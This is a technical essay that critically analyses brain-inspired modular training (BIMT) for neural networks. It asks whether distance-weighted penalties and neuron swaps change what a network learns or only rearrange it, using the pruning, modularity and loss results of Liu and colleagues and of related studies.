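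The amount of shrinkage depends on when training stops. For the formulas, Liu and colleagues lower λ to 0.001 for the last 5,000 steps. At that strength even the far neuron would have a gain of 0.998, so most of the shrinkage is reversible. But an idle neuron usually stays idle, so which connections survive the middle of training probably matters more to the final network than the shrinkage does.

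### The regression comparison

The theory suggests that L1 + local and BIMT should learn different weights from L1, and that L1 + swap should not. The small regression comparison by Liu and colleagues allows a first check of this. It used networks with two hidden layers on a task where both outputs depend on the products x₁x₄ and x₂x₃.

In the drawings, BIMT has the simplest circuit, with two parallel modules. The caption ranks the unpenalised network as having the lowest test loss, followed by BIMT and then L1. It doesn't rank L1 + local or L1 + swap, which the text describes as reasonably interpretable. The preprint calls BIMT's loss of accuracy relative to the unpenalised network "small", and the journal version changes this to "moderate".

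BIMT was both simpler and more accurate than L1 here, which counts in favour of length weighting. If BIMT were only a stronger sparsity penalty, we would expect its simpler circuit to have a higher loss than L1's. BIMT's weaker shrinkage of short, useful connections could explain the result, but only if the two penalties had about the same average strength. If λ was the same in both arms, BIMT's penalty was stronger, and its lower loss would need another explanation, such as L1 training having settled into a worse solution. BIMT also isn't always more accurate, since its loss is higher than L1's on two of the three formula tasks in the later comparison.

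This task is hard for length weighting without swaps. If the inputs are in numerical order across a width of 2, their positions are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A hidden neuron connected to x₂ and x₃ can sit between them, for a total horizontal distance of 0.5, but one connected to x₁ and x₄ needs at least 1.5. BIMT can fix this by swapping x₂ and x₄, which puts each pair 0.5 apart. L1 + local has no swaps, so it has to keep long connections or leave out the product x₁x₄. This fits the BIMT paper's drawing of the L1 + local network, which still has non-local connections and is presented as an example of gradient descent getting stuck.

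However, uniform L1 should also favour two modules on this task, because a hidden neuron that reads two inputs needs fewer weights than one that reads all four. If plain L1 failed to find them, the more likely reason is that training did not reach the best L1 solution. Length weighting may then have helped training reach a solution that both penalties favour. The learned network would still be different, but better L1 training might remove the difference.

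### The pruning frontier

Readers have to judge the drawings by eye, so the pruning experiment in the preprint's appendix is better evidence. Liu and colleagues traced a trade-off frontier for each training method and report that BIMT and L1 + local had the best frontiers, ahead of L1.

A better frontier means that the weights themselves are different, and that the network concentrates more of its function in fewer of them. Neither rival view easily explains this. A neater arrangement of the same network would have the same frontier. The simplest explanation based on sparsity also fails, because the networks being compared have equal numbers of remaining parameters.

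The ranking of the arms also matches the theory, since the two with distance in the loss, BIMT and L1 + local, did better than the rest, including L1 + swap. Those two did about equally well, which suggests that swaps add little to pruning on this task, even if they make the drawing clearer. This goes against the idea that the benefit comes mainly from swaps shortening the useful connections. The distance term may instead make most of its difference early in training, while many neurons could still take on each function.

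The experiment has serious limits. It covers one toy task, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for the drawings or the frontiers. They varied the pruning threshold but not the penalty strength, λ. An L1 network trained with a different λ might have a better frontier, and matching the number of parameters after training doesn't correct for a poor choice of λ. They also didn't retrain the networks after pruning, and retraining might have narrowed the gap. They present the result as a side benefit of BIMT and leave a full study of pruning to future work.

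The lack of seeds matters because the networks are sensitive to their starting weights. In the modular addition task, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the starting weights and trained again. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left the modules mostly in the same positions but produced quite different connections from the second hidden layer to the output. They suggest that training has many branching points, where a tiny change can lead to a different solution. Different seeds also produced different patterns of modules, though some features recurred, such as a motif joining three neurons to one in the next layer.

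A difference between one L1 network and one BIMT network is weak evidence by itself, because two BIMT networks can also differ. The comparison needs enough seeds to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the starting weights. When a journal reviewer asked about repeated trials, Liu and colleagues added five seeds for the eight-task accuracy and modularity tables. BIMT's higher modularity score (Q) makes it less likely that its apparent advantage is due to chance. But these tables don't replicate the pruning result, the one that holds the number of parameters equal.

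### Does locality impose structure that the task lacks?

If length weighting changes the network, it may also push the network towards modules that the task doesn't have. The preference for two modules over one loop shows why this objection becomes more serious as the effect gets stronger.

The modules' advantage depended on placing the neurons on a line. If the designer instead places each layer on a circle, with positions 0 and 3 next to each other, and measures distance around the circle, the loop's shortest horizontal wiring falls from 6 to 4. This is the same as for the two modules, so the penalty no longer favours either network. Liu and colleagues allow a very wide class of spaces, which includes circles. The designer's choice of shape can therefore determine whether training favours modules, even when the task and the number of weights stay the same.

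Liu and colleagues list the need to choose a space as a limitation, since it may require prior knowledge of the task, but add that this might be "a feature not a bug, especially for neuromorphic computing". Neuromorphic computing uses hardware modelled on the brain, where connections can have a physical length. Shorter wiring is useful on such hardware whether or not it reflects the structure of the task.

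The reply also works when the inputs have a known layout. For handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues arrange the pixels in two dimensions and place the whole network in three. Nearby pixels often belong to the same stroke, so a preference for short connections is a reasonable assumption about images. The part of the image that the network uses shrinks during training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the removal of pixels at the image's edges that are always zero. This shrinkage isn't evidence for the assumption, because weights from those pixels never affect the task loss and a uniform penalty would remove them too.

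I don't think the reply works for the purpose given in the paper's title, understanding what a network has learned. Someone using BIMT to discover a task's structure doesn't yet know which space suits the task. Swaps help by letting training determine the order of the neurons, but they can't change the layout from a line to a circle.

The formula tasks offer some reassurance because their structure is known. On the formulas with independent parts, one output depends only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, and BIMT divided the network along exactly these lines. In the example with shared features, it left three active neurons in one hidden layer, corresponding to the three squares that the outputs share. However, Liu and colleagues chose these formulas because they were modular, so the results show that BIMT can find existing modules, but not whether it creates modules where the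 task has none. A better test would use a task with no useful division and check whether BIMT still produces a higher Q than equally sparse L1 networks.

The permutation group is a harder case. BIMT left nine active neurons in the layer that represents each group element. Liu and colleagues take this to agree exactly with representation theory, in which a 3 × 3 matrix, with nine entries, can represent each element. In an appendix to the preprint, they tested whether a linear transformation could turn the matrices into the learned values. The best fit left an error of 0.56, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than predicting zero everywhere. The nine neurons do carry information about the group, including whether a permutation is odd or even, but the matching number didn't mean that the network had learned the expected matrices or a linear transformation of them.

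If locality does impose the wrong structure, the length-weighted network should lose more accuracy than an L1 network with equally few weights. That comparison could show whether locality guides learning usefully or distorts it, but the published accuracy figures don't include it. In their reply to the same reviewer, Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear whether BIMT's lower performance comes from sparsity or modularity.

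## The case that coordinates arrange and display a network without changing it

Uniform L1 may already learn the modules, and coordinates may do little more than make them visible. Ordinary training leaves a module's neurons scattered along the layer, with connections that cross those of other modules. A distance-weighted penalty gathers these neurons in one place, where they are easier to see as a group.

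Coordinates provably arrange a network without changing it when they are used only to swap neurons under a uniform penalty. No such proof exists for full BIMT, because its length-weighted penalty also changes the weights. For BIMT, the question is how much of the visible improvement comes from the arrangement alone.

### Why L1 + swap learns the same network as L1

Write θ for all the weights and biases, F(θ) for the task loss plus the uniform penalty, and Pθ for the same network with its hidden neurons reordered, each neuron's weights and bias moving together. Permutation symmetry means that F(Pθ) = F(θ) for every θ. Taking the gradient of both sides gives ∇F(Pθ) = P∇F(θ), so the reordered network has the same gradients in a different order. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η then gives

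Pθ − η∇F(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇F(θ))

The right-hand side is the step the original network would have taken, reordered. The same holds for every later step, as long as both networks are trained on the same examples in the same order. Any number of swaps made during training combine into a single reordering of the L1 network.

Liu and colleagues train with Adam, which sets the size of each weight's steps using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. The proof still works if a swap moves these averages along with the weights, but they don't mention whether it does. If their code leaves the averages behind, each neuron gets the step sizes of the neuron it replaced. With Adam's usual settings, the average of the squared gradient keeps 82% of its old value after the 200 steps between swaps. An active neuron that moved into an idle neuron's place could then take steps up to about six and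 a half times too large. This could lead training to a different solution, but there is no reason to expect a more modular one.

Rounding is a smaller complication, because reordering the neurons changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so changes the last digits of the results. Tiny noise in the starting weights can alter the final network, so rounding errors might too. L1 and L1 + swap could therefore end up with different connections even from the same seed, but averaged over many seeds they should have the same accuracy, modularity score Q and pruning frontier. This makes L1 + swap a useful placebo. Any gap between it and plain L1 comes from luck or a side effect of the optimiser, and BIMT's advantage over L1 should be larger than that gap.

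The argument also changes how to read the drawings from the small regression problem. Liu and colleagues judged the L1 network non-modular but found the one with swaps reasonably interpretable. In principle, these are two drawings of the same network, so any gain in clarity comes from the layout. Someone who judges an L1 network non-modular from a drawing in arbitrary order may be judging mostly the order. Measuring Q would settle the matter, but the published Q scores don't cover this task.

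### Placing the neurons after training

If swaps under a uniform penalty don't affect learning, a designer doesn't need to make them during training. The designer could train with L1, prune the small weights, and then search once for the order that minimises the total of |x₁ − x₂|·|w|. This would also remove the worry that the choice of space imposes structure on the network, because the same finished network could be laid out on a line, a circle or a grid without changing its function or its Q.

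*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* reports a search for positions of the macaque monkey's cortical areas that would shorten the total wiring, with every connection between areas left as it was. The search used simulated annealing, which accepts some worse arrangements early on to avoid getting stuck. Each step rotated the positions of three areas and recomputed the total wiring length, which eventually fell by up to 32%.

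Annealing would also escape the trap in the earlier example with two interleaved modules, because it can accept a first exchange that saves nothing. This slower search is practical after training because it runs only once.

*KAN 2.0* (2024) applies BIMT's swap step to trained networks in this way, under the name auto_swap. It is mainly about Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, but its experiments include ordinary networks too. The tutorial *Interpretability 10A* trains a KAN to 100% test accuracy, runs auto_swap, draws the network, and then prunes it. The training command sets a penalty strength but no distances.

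*KAN 2.0* uses two tasks with a known structure. The parity task has ten input bits and five outputs, and each output depends on its own pair of bits. After training, auto_swap revealed the modules in both kinds of network, although those in the KAN were simpler. This is good evidence that layout alone can reveal modules.

The other task takes a majority vote within each of three groups of three bits, then a majority vote of the three results. The KAN's modules were visible even before auto_swap, which only made the diagram tidier. In the ordinary network, some of the structure was visible in the first layer, but the overall organisation remained unclear with or without auto_swap. Either this network had no clean modules, or the search stopped at a poor arrangement. A better search could rule out the second explanation. If the network has no clean modules, rearranging its neurons can't help,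 and the designer has to change the training.

### A recurrent network on a grid

*Growing Brains* has the most careful measurements of anatomical modularity in this literature. Liu and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which hidden neurons feed back into one another at every time step, and placed its 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid inside a unit square. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. It had 17 outputs and 53 inputs, 20 of which identified the task. The tasks share subtasks, so a good solution can reuse groups of neurons.

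The penalty combines a uniform L1 term on all weights and biases with a distance term on only the recurrent weights, which connect hidden neurons. The total penalty on a recurrent weight is λ(1 + A·D) times its absolute value, where D is the distance between the two neurons it connects. The main experiment uses A = 1 and λ = 0.00001. BIMT adds swaps as before.

About 100 of the 400 neurons mattered after training. Liu and colleagues grouped these into functional clusters according to how much each neuron's activity varied in each task, without using positions. They then asked whether the clusters were also compact on the grid, using two measures that are lower when they are:

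- The isolated fraction is the share of neurons that have no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours.
- The average cluster size must refer to how far a cluster spreads, because shuffling the neurons can't change how many belong to it.

For comparison, both measures were recomputed after each of 10,000 shuffles of the important neurons. The BIMT network scored far below its shuffled copies. The L1 and unpenalised networks each scored within the range of their shuffled copies.

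Comparing each network with its own shuffled copies was the right choice. A hundred neurons scattered over the whole grid average about two important neighbours each, while neurons packed into the middle have up to eight. A raw comparison would have favoured BIMT simply because its neurons are crowded together.

But the L1 result was certain in advance. If every hidden neuron's starting weights come from the same distribution, all orderings of the trained L1 network's neurons are equally likely. The trained order is then equivalent to a random shuffle, so it has a one in twenty chance of landing in the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, however modular the network is. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the L1 network had any modular structure to arrange.

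The two measures use only the positions and the cluster labels, so someone could take any network with functional clusters, place each cluster in its own corner of the grid, and get an excellent score without changing a weight. Liu and colleagues start from the finding that recurrent networks trained on such tasks develop functional clusters without any distance term.

A more informative control would be an L1 network whose neurons are placed after training to minimize wiring length, without using the clusters. The result would then be compared with 10,000 shuffles. If the placed L1 network scored as well as BIMT, coordinates would have added only the arrangement. If it scored worse even after a thorough search for good placements, BIMT must have learned different connections that tie functionally similar neurons together more closely.

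The 20 tasks aren't ideal for this control. Liu and colleagues note that a network can solve them using only connections from each neuron to itself. These connections have zero length wherever the neuron sits, so if an L1 network relied on them, the search could not shorten its wiring. Liu and colleagues also used a harder set of 84 tasks that requires connections between neurons, so the control would be more informative there.

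The BIMT picture also has active neurons in the middle of the grid and idle ones around the edge, which makes it look like a brain. Liu and colleagues describe the network as learning to prune its peripheral neurons. Rearrangement alone can produce this pattern. In the macaque study, areas with fewer connections moved to the edge while every connection stayed the same, because placing an area far from the others adds the least wiring length when it has few connections. The same applies to neurons.

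### How strong was the distance term?

Liu and colleagues place the neuron in row i and column j at (i/20, j/20), so the distance between two neurons should be the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, divided by 20. They print a division by 20², or 400. The choice matters a great deal for the cost of a recurrent weight at A = 1:

| Connection | Cost before λ, dividing by 20 | Cost before λ, dividing by 400 |
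|---|---|---|
| A neuron to itself | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours in the same row | 1.05 | 1.0025 |
| Average pair | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| Opposite corners | 2.9 | 1.095 |

With the printed formula, the penalty would be almost exactly uniform L1, and nearly all of the effect would have to come from the swaps. The formula is probably a misprint. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, an extended abstract by Liu, Khona and colleagues on the same experiment, divides by 20 rather than 400. The full paper also reports a second peak of fairly strong connections at a distance of about 0.6, which Liu and colleagues attribute to links between modules. No two neurons could be that far apart if distances were divided by 400.

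Even with the correct formula, the longest connection is penalized only 2.9 times as heavily as the shortest, compared with about 21 times in the formula experiments. A fairly mild preference for short connections, together with swaps, was enough to produce clear anatomical clusters, as expected if most of the visible order comes from arrangement.

### The frontiers for one and two dimensions

*Growing Brains* also plots task error against the number of active neurons and against wiring length, the total length of all connections with a weight above 0.01. On the two-dimensional grid, BIMT had a better trade-off frontier than L1 for both measures of sparsity.

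The wiring-length result is hard to interpret because the L1 network's neurons are in random order, and two random points on the grid are about 0.67 apart. Moving the neurons would shorten the wiring without reducing accuracy. Only BIMT's neurons were moved, so a fair comparison here also needs the L1 network after its neurons are moved.

Rearranging neurons doesn't change how many are active, so it can't explain the other result. If BIMT reaches the same error with fewer active neurons, it has learned a different network. This is the strongest evidence in *Growing Brains* against the view that coordinates only arrange a network.

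But the advantage disappeared in the other two experiments. BIMT's frontier was similar to L1's when Liu and colleagues placed the hidden neurons on a line instead of a grid, and again on the 84 harder tasks. In both cases, BIMT still produced anatomical clusters and L1 didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude from the harder tasks that anatomical modularity can come without sacrificing performance or sparsity. We would also expect these results if BIMT finds much the same network as L1 and arranges its neurons in space.

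The 84-task network was also laid out on a line rather than a grid, so these results don't show whether the advantage depends on easy tasks or on two dimensions. A neuron on a line has two nearest neighbours instead of four, so keeping connections short may be a greater disadvantage there. Running the harder tasks on the grid would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A measure that ignores position

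Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested the two components of BIMT separately. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to move an agent to a goal in a grid world. The penalty was the logarithm of one plus the weight times an adjusted distance, so it differs somewhat from L1.

They trained networks with and without distance weighting, and with and without swaps. Without distance weighting, they used penalty strengths ten times lower so that the networks had similar success rates. They then divided each network into modules twice, once by its weights and once by which neurons were active together, and scored how well the two divisions agreed. Neither division uses positions, so rearranging the neurons can't change the score.

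Distance weighting improved the agreement, and more so as the penalty got stronger, but swaps did not. We would expect the swap result from the symmetry argument, at least under a uniform penalty. The distance-weighting result, however, is direct evidence that coordinates can change a network as well as arrange it.

Soligo and colleagues also measured isolation, the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. Both distance weighting and swaps increased isolation, though the increases were smaller at strong penalties. If the symmetry argument is right, the gain from swaps must come from the networks that also had distance weighting, where a swap lowers the penalty on important connections. A gain from swaps under the uniform penalty would need another explanation, such as optimiser averages that were not moved in the swap.

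### What the drawings leave out

Even when the modules are real, a drawing can exaggerate how clean they are. Liu and colleagues divide each weight by the largest in its layer to set the thickness of its line. A weight of 0.1 is drawn at 2% of full thickness if the largest weight is 5, but at 10% if the largest is 1. Readers therefore can't compare sparsity by eye between two drawings, or between two layers of the same drawing.

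Thin lines can also add up to a large total weight. Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights, with 100 at full strength and 9,900 at 1% of full strength. The thin lines would be practically invisible, but their weights would total 99 units, compared with 100 for the visible lines. Q includes all of these weights, so a network could look cleanly divided and still have a modest Q if its faint connections run between the modules. Pruning before drawing would remove this discrepancy, provided that the designer also reports the pruned network's accuracy.

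Position can lead readers to infer relationships that aren't there. In the handwritten-digit network, swaps put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the digits look alike. That is plausible, but if ten outputs are arranged in a row at random, any given pair will be neighbours one time in five. It would take repeated runs to tell whether 1 and 7 end up together more often than that.

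A single drawing is harder to trust because it is sensitive to the starting weights. For modular addition, though, Liu and colleagues found similar tree-like structures across noise levels and seeds, usually with an odd number of modules, which they interpret as a form of majority voting. They argue that this shared structure may be enough for interpretation, but they also want a theory that would separate superficial changes from fundamental ones.

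Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons have the same list of weights when sorted by size within each layer. If the sorted lists differ, the change goes beyond relabelling. Comparing the lists is a quick way to check whether the noise produced a new network or only rearranged the same one.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing a connectivity graph is useful only for small networks. One matrix between two layers of 4,000 neurons has 16 million weights, so even if 99.9% of them were zero, the graph would still have 16,000 lines. If the main benefit of coordinates is a readable picture, that benefit shrinks as networks grow.

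### What a fixed location is good for

The natural reply is that neurons' locations are useful for more than drawing the network. Anyone who wants to inspect or disable a module has to know where it is, and hardware is cheaper to build if connected neurons are close together.

The modular addition network gives some support for the first use. Liu and colleagues used the drawing to identify three modules, then disabled each in turn. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% and 34%, which confirmed that all three modules mattered.

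But researchers can also find modules without coordinates. Soligo and colleagues used a program that groups neurons by their connections and activity. They then replaced all the parameters of one module with a large negative value, and the agent made 95% fewer moves up or down. In another network, disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. They had trained these networks with a distance term, but to disable a module they needed only a list of its neurons, which would work even if the neurons were scattered across the layer.

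Locations also don't carry over from one network to another. In *Growing Brains*, rotating the whole grid by 90 degrees or reflecting it leaves every distance unchanged, and no other part of the penalty depends on position. Each layout therefore has eight equally good versions, so finding a module in the top left of one network is no reason to expect it there in the next.

Liu and colleagues argue that a localised module would help with new tasks because new inputs could easily be routed to it. They say purely functional clusters, by contrast, can disappear when the correlations between inputs change. They didn't test either claim by adding tasks or changing the inputs. In ordinary software, an input can connect to scattered neurons as easily as to adjacent ones, so localisation would make routing easier only if distance carried some penalty outside training. They also say that recurrent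 connections help preserve a module for future tasks, but an L1 network keeps its connections however its neurons are arranged.

The strongest argument for giving neurons fixed locations comes from hardware, where longer connections require more physical resources. *Growing Brains* shows shorter wiring at the same error, though it measures length in grid units rather than on a chip. Training with distances could shorten wiring more than rearranging neurons afterwards, since some wiring patterns, such as the loop in the earlier example, remain long in every arrangement. But Liu and colleagues compared BIMT only with L1 networks whose neurons were in arbitrary order, so it is unclear how much of the reduction requires a distance term during training.

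## Accuracy lost at each penalty strength

A distance term could make networks more modular and still be a poor choice if uniform L1 gives most of the same structure with better predictions. Among the eight tasks that Liu and colleagues tested, BIMT classifies about as accurately as L1, but its loss is roughly two and a half to seven times higher on three of the four tasks with a numerical output. That higher loss could come from the distance term or from a difference in the strength of the two penalties, and a comparison at a single strength can't show which.

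### Losses and accuracies on eight tasks

Each entry below is a mean over five random seeds, with the reported spread.

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | loss, × 10⁻³ | 5.2 ± 1.0 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 7.4 ± 1.0 |
| Formulas with shared features | loss, × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.5 |
| Formula computed in stages | loss, × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 13 ± 3 |
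| In-context regression | loss, × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 ± 1.8 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 18 ± 4 |
| Two moons | accuracy, % | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Modular addition | accuracy, % | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Permutation group | accuracy, % | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| MNIST | accuracy, % | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 98.4 ± 0.3 | 98.2 ± 0.3 |

Liu and colleagues summarise these results as "no or a modest performance drop". They used almost the same words in the preprint, where the table had no L1 column or spreads.

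The accuracies fit the description. The methods tie at 100% on three tasks, and the gap between L1 and BIMT on MNIST is smaller than the spread. That gap is about 20 extra mistakes on the standard test set of 10,000 images.

BIMT's loss is 6.7 times L1's on the formulas with shared features, 7.2 times on the formula computed in stages, and 2.5 times on in-context regression. The first two gaps are several times larger than the spreads. BIMT has the lower loss only on the formulas with independent parts, and that difference is within the spread.

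On both of the tasks where BIMT's loss rises sevenfold, L1's loss is close to the unpenalised network's, so the distance term reduces accuracy compared with L1. There is still a case for calling the reduction "modest". On the formula computed in stages, the output ranges from 0 to about 2.8, and BIMT's loss of 0.0013 means a typical error of 0.036, compared with 0.013 for L1. Someone who wants a readable diagram of how a network computes this formula would probably accept either error.

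Accuracy changes only when a network's top answer changes, so a network can become much less confident without losing any accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained the modular addition networks on cross-entropy, a loss that depends on confidence, but they report only the accuracies. The ties at 100% could therefore hide differences like those on the formulas.

### What L1 achieves at a lower loss

On the formulas with shared features and the formula computed in stages, L1 produced roughly three-quarters of BIMT's rise in Q with little or no extra loss. The remaining quarter came with a sevenfold increase in loss, which is worthwhile only if the modules are very useful.

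On the permutation group, by contrast, L1 produced only about half of the rise in Q, and both methods were perfectly accurate. On MNIST, BIMT more than doubled L1's Q and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. So the distance term seems to reduce accuracy less where L1 falls short than where L1 already does well. In-context regression doesn't fit this pattern, since L1 did not raise Q there and BIMT's higher Q came with a clearly higher loss.

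The ties deserve some suspicion, though, because the table gives L1's Q at only one penalty strength. If L1 is still at 100% accuracy there, a stronger penalty might have raised its Q without causing any mistakes.

### How much of the cost is due to a stronger penalty

If Liu and colleagues kept λ the same when they set A = 0 for L1, the uniform penalty on the formula tasks was only about an eighth as strong as BIMT's. Strengthening either penalty raises the loss, and the one-weight example shows roughly how quickly.

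With a task loss of ½(w − c)², a surviving weight shrinks by λd, which adds ½(λd)² to the task loss, so the added loss grows with the square of the penalty. On the formula computed in stages, L1 adds about 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ to the unpenalised loss and BIMT adds about 11.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 20 times as much. A uniform penalty about four and a half times stronger than L1's would have added as much loss as BIMT, provided that the same weights survived. This figure is rough because L1's added loss is only slightly larger than the spreads. But an eightfold difference in strength would be more than enough to explain the whole gap, even if distance played no role.

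If the L1 penalty instead had a weight of λ per unit, as an ordinary L1 penalty does, it was slightly stronger than BIMT's average penalty, and this explanation fails. Liu and colleagues don't say which weight they used.

The published values of λ are hard to interpret. On MNIST, λ ends at 0.3. If it multiplied the sum over all weights, as in the published formula, a network that outputs zero for every digit would have a squared error of 0.1, averaged over the ten outputs, and no penalty. To do better, a network would need a total absolute weight below 0.67, since every connection has a length of at least 0.5. Spread over several layers, so little weight couldn't bring any output close to 1. Yet BIMT reached 98.2% accuracy, so the code probably divides the penalty by the number of weights, much as Shi and colleagues' penalty does. If so, the same λ penalizes each weight less in a larger layer,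 and penalty strengths from different tasks or papers aren't comparable.

### One schedule gives one point

Liu and colleagues change λ in stages during training:

| Tasks | λ in each stage | Steps in each stage |
|---|---|---|
| The three formula tasks | 0.001, 0.01, 0.001 | 5,000, 10,000, 5,000 |
| Modular addition and permutation group | 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 5,000, 10,000, 5,000 |
| In-context regression and MNIST | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 | 10,000 each |

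For two moons, they give a single value of 0.01.

The three-stage schedules fit the task first, then remove connections, then relax the penalty so that the surviving weights can grow back. Most of the final loss on the formulas should therefore come from missing connections. The four-stage schedule for in-context regression only increases λ, so training ends with the strongest penalty and the most shrunken weights. The final loss there also includes any error caused by this shrinkage, and a short last stage at low λ might remove part of BIMT's deficit.

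Each schedule produces one network per method and seed, so each method has only one combination of loss and sparsity. This settles which method is better only if one is better on both measures. On the formulas with shared features, BIMT has the higher Q but L1 has the lower loss. Raising L1's λ until its Q reached BIMT's 0.543 would presumably raise its loss too. Distance weighting is worth having on this task only if that loss would be above 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, and nobody has published L1's loss at that Q.

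The four-stage schedule passes through four penalty strengths, but the table reports results only for the last. Recording the loss and sparsity at the end of each stage would have given a rough curve of loss against sparsity for every method, with almost no extra work.

Nainani's MNIST study has the same limitation, because Nainani trained one network per regime, using the BIMT code's default settings. In each network, Nainani compared images of 3 and 8 to look for a circuit that detects circles. The BIMT circuit classified these digits with 97.04% accuracy and the L1 circuit with 96.08%, which Nainani calls comparable.

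The L1 + swap network should be the L1 network in a different order, so comparing the two shows how much results can differ between equivalent networks. Nainani measured how far each circuit's outputs were from those of the full network. For circles, the gap was 2.34 with L1, 1.95 with L1 + swap and 1.27 with BIMT. For a second circuit that detects straight lines, it was 1.38, 1.69 and 1.33. L1 and L1 + swap therefore differ by 0.3 to 0.4, in opposite directions on the two circuits. BIMT's lead over L1 is 1.07 for circles and 0.05 for lines. Nainani's confidence intervals come from resampling images, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

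### What a fair frontier requires

Pruning research had this problem before modularity research did. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) complain that papers report too few points on each trade-off curve and no averages. They recommend reporting at least five operating points over a range of compression levels, with means and standard deviations, and testing at least three combinations of dataset and architecture, including large modern ones. They also recommend plotting competing methods together and using the same code for them as far as possible.

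Comparing the two penalties means training networks with each one at several values of λ, with several seeds per value. The ranges of λ can differ, as long as the results for both penalties cover the same levels of sparsity.

The measure of sparsity matters as much as the number of points. Suppose the network w* minimises the task loss plus λ Σ|w|. Any network with the same or lower total absolute weight has a penalty no higher than w*'s. If its task loss were lower, w* wouldn't be the minimum. So if sparsity is measured by total absolute weight, no method can beat a perfectly trained uniform L1 penalty on the training loss. The same argument with Σ d|w| shows that no method can beat a perfectly trained length-weighted penalty if sparsity is measured by weighted length.

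A fair measure should not favour either method by construction, and the number of weights above a threshold is the obvious candidate. Wiring length favours the distance-weighted penalty, which is another reason to discount the frontier that Liu and colleagues plotted using that measure in *Growing Brains*.

### Rewards in small navigation tasks

Soligo and colleagues come closer to a real trade-off curve because they varied the penalty strength in their grid-world networks, both with and without distance weighting. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so the average reward, or return, is the success rate.

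Their penalty is

λ · Σ log( (d − 0.95)·|w| + 1 )

Neurons in adjacent layers are between 1 and about 1.41 apart, so the factor d − 0.95 ranges from 0.05 for a connection straight ahead to 0.46 for the longest. For weights near zero, the penalty is therefore about nine times as steep on the longest connection as on the shortest. The logarithm flattens as weights grow, and it flattens faster for long connections, so at a weight of 5 the ratio is only 3.5. Distance thus has most influence on which small weights disappear, and a large weight on a long connection is relatively safe.

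The logarithm also penalizes one large weight less than two weights of half the size, whereas L1 penalizes both cases equally. Soligo and colleagues found that the logarithmic penalty gave more isolated modules than L1 at a similar return. That gain comes from the shape of the penalty, which can be used without coordinates.

During training, Soligo and colleagues relocate neurons with a step like BIMT's swap, considering only the ten most strongly connected neurons in each layer. The penalty is zero for the first 20% of training and rises to its full strength by 30%. They then remove every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer, along with the weakest neurons, and continue training without a penalty. This last step reverses the penalty's shrinking of the remaining weights, so any remaining loss of reward should come mainly from the missing connections.

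The loss depended heavily on the task. These are the average drops over ten seeds, relative to unpenalised networks, at the strength where modules first appeared:

| Task | λ | Drop in return |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among moving obstacles | about 0.02 | 11.4% |
| The same in three dimensions | about 0.04 | 12.5% |
| Go to the correct one of two keys | about 0.02 | 0.8% |

The inputs the networks relied on may explain this. In the obstacle tasks, as λ increased, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, which the agent has to avoid. In the key task, they kept the input that identifies the correct key at every strength, since the task is impossible without it. One network for this task still succeeded 94% of the time at λ = 0.12. At λ values well beyond the range of the main experiments, both return and sparsity collapsed.

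In the video game Pong, every network trained at λ = 0.045 still had a perfect score. The smallest networks with a perfect score had 37 parameters, down from 435 without a penalty. These networks formed a single module, so they show that a network can become much sparser without scoring lower, but they are little evidence about modularity.

These drops are measured against networks with no penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of the distance term. The arms without distance weighting are a better comparison. Their λ was ten times lower, which was about right because the factor d − 0.95 averages roughly 0.13 for randomly chosen neurons, so removing it makes the penalty about eight times stronger.

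Soligo and colleagues plotted return against sparsity for every arm, measuring sparsity as the share of weights below 1% of the largest in their layer. This measure ignores connection length, so the plot is close to the performance-sparsity frontier that the BIMT table lacks. Distance weighting alone made the networks less sparse at a given return. Relocation compensated for this, particularly at strong penalties.

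In these tasks, the distance term without relocation was a worse way to get sparsity than a uniform penalty. It improved the alignment between wiring and activity but reduced accuracy, and relocation recovered at least part of that loss. These results disagree with the BIMT preprint's pruning sweep, where L1 + local did as well as full BIMT and better than L1.

The timing of the penalty may explain the difference. BIMT applies the penalty from the first step, when a well-placed neuron can still take over a function. Soligo and colleagues add it only after the network has learned the task. By then some useful connections are long, and without relocation the network has to lose them or keep them at a high penalty. They give a similar reason why relocation matters in their schedule. Training both versions with an early and a late penalty would test this.

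### A sweep with matched average strength

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of both penalties in recurrent spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The networks had 128 hidden neurons and learned to classify recordings of spoken digits. Unusually, the neurons' positions are trainable, and the distance between two neurons sets how long a pulse takes to travel between them.

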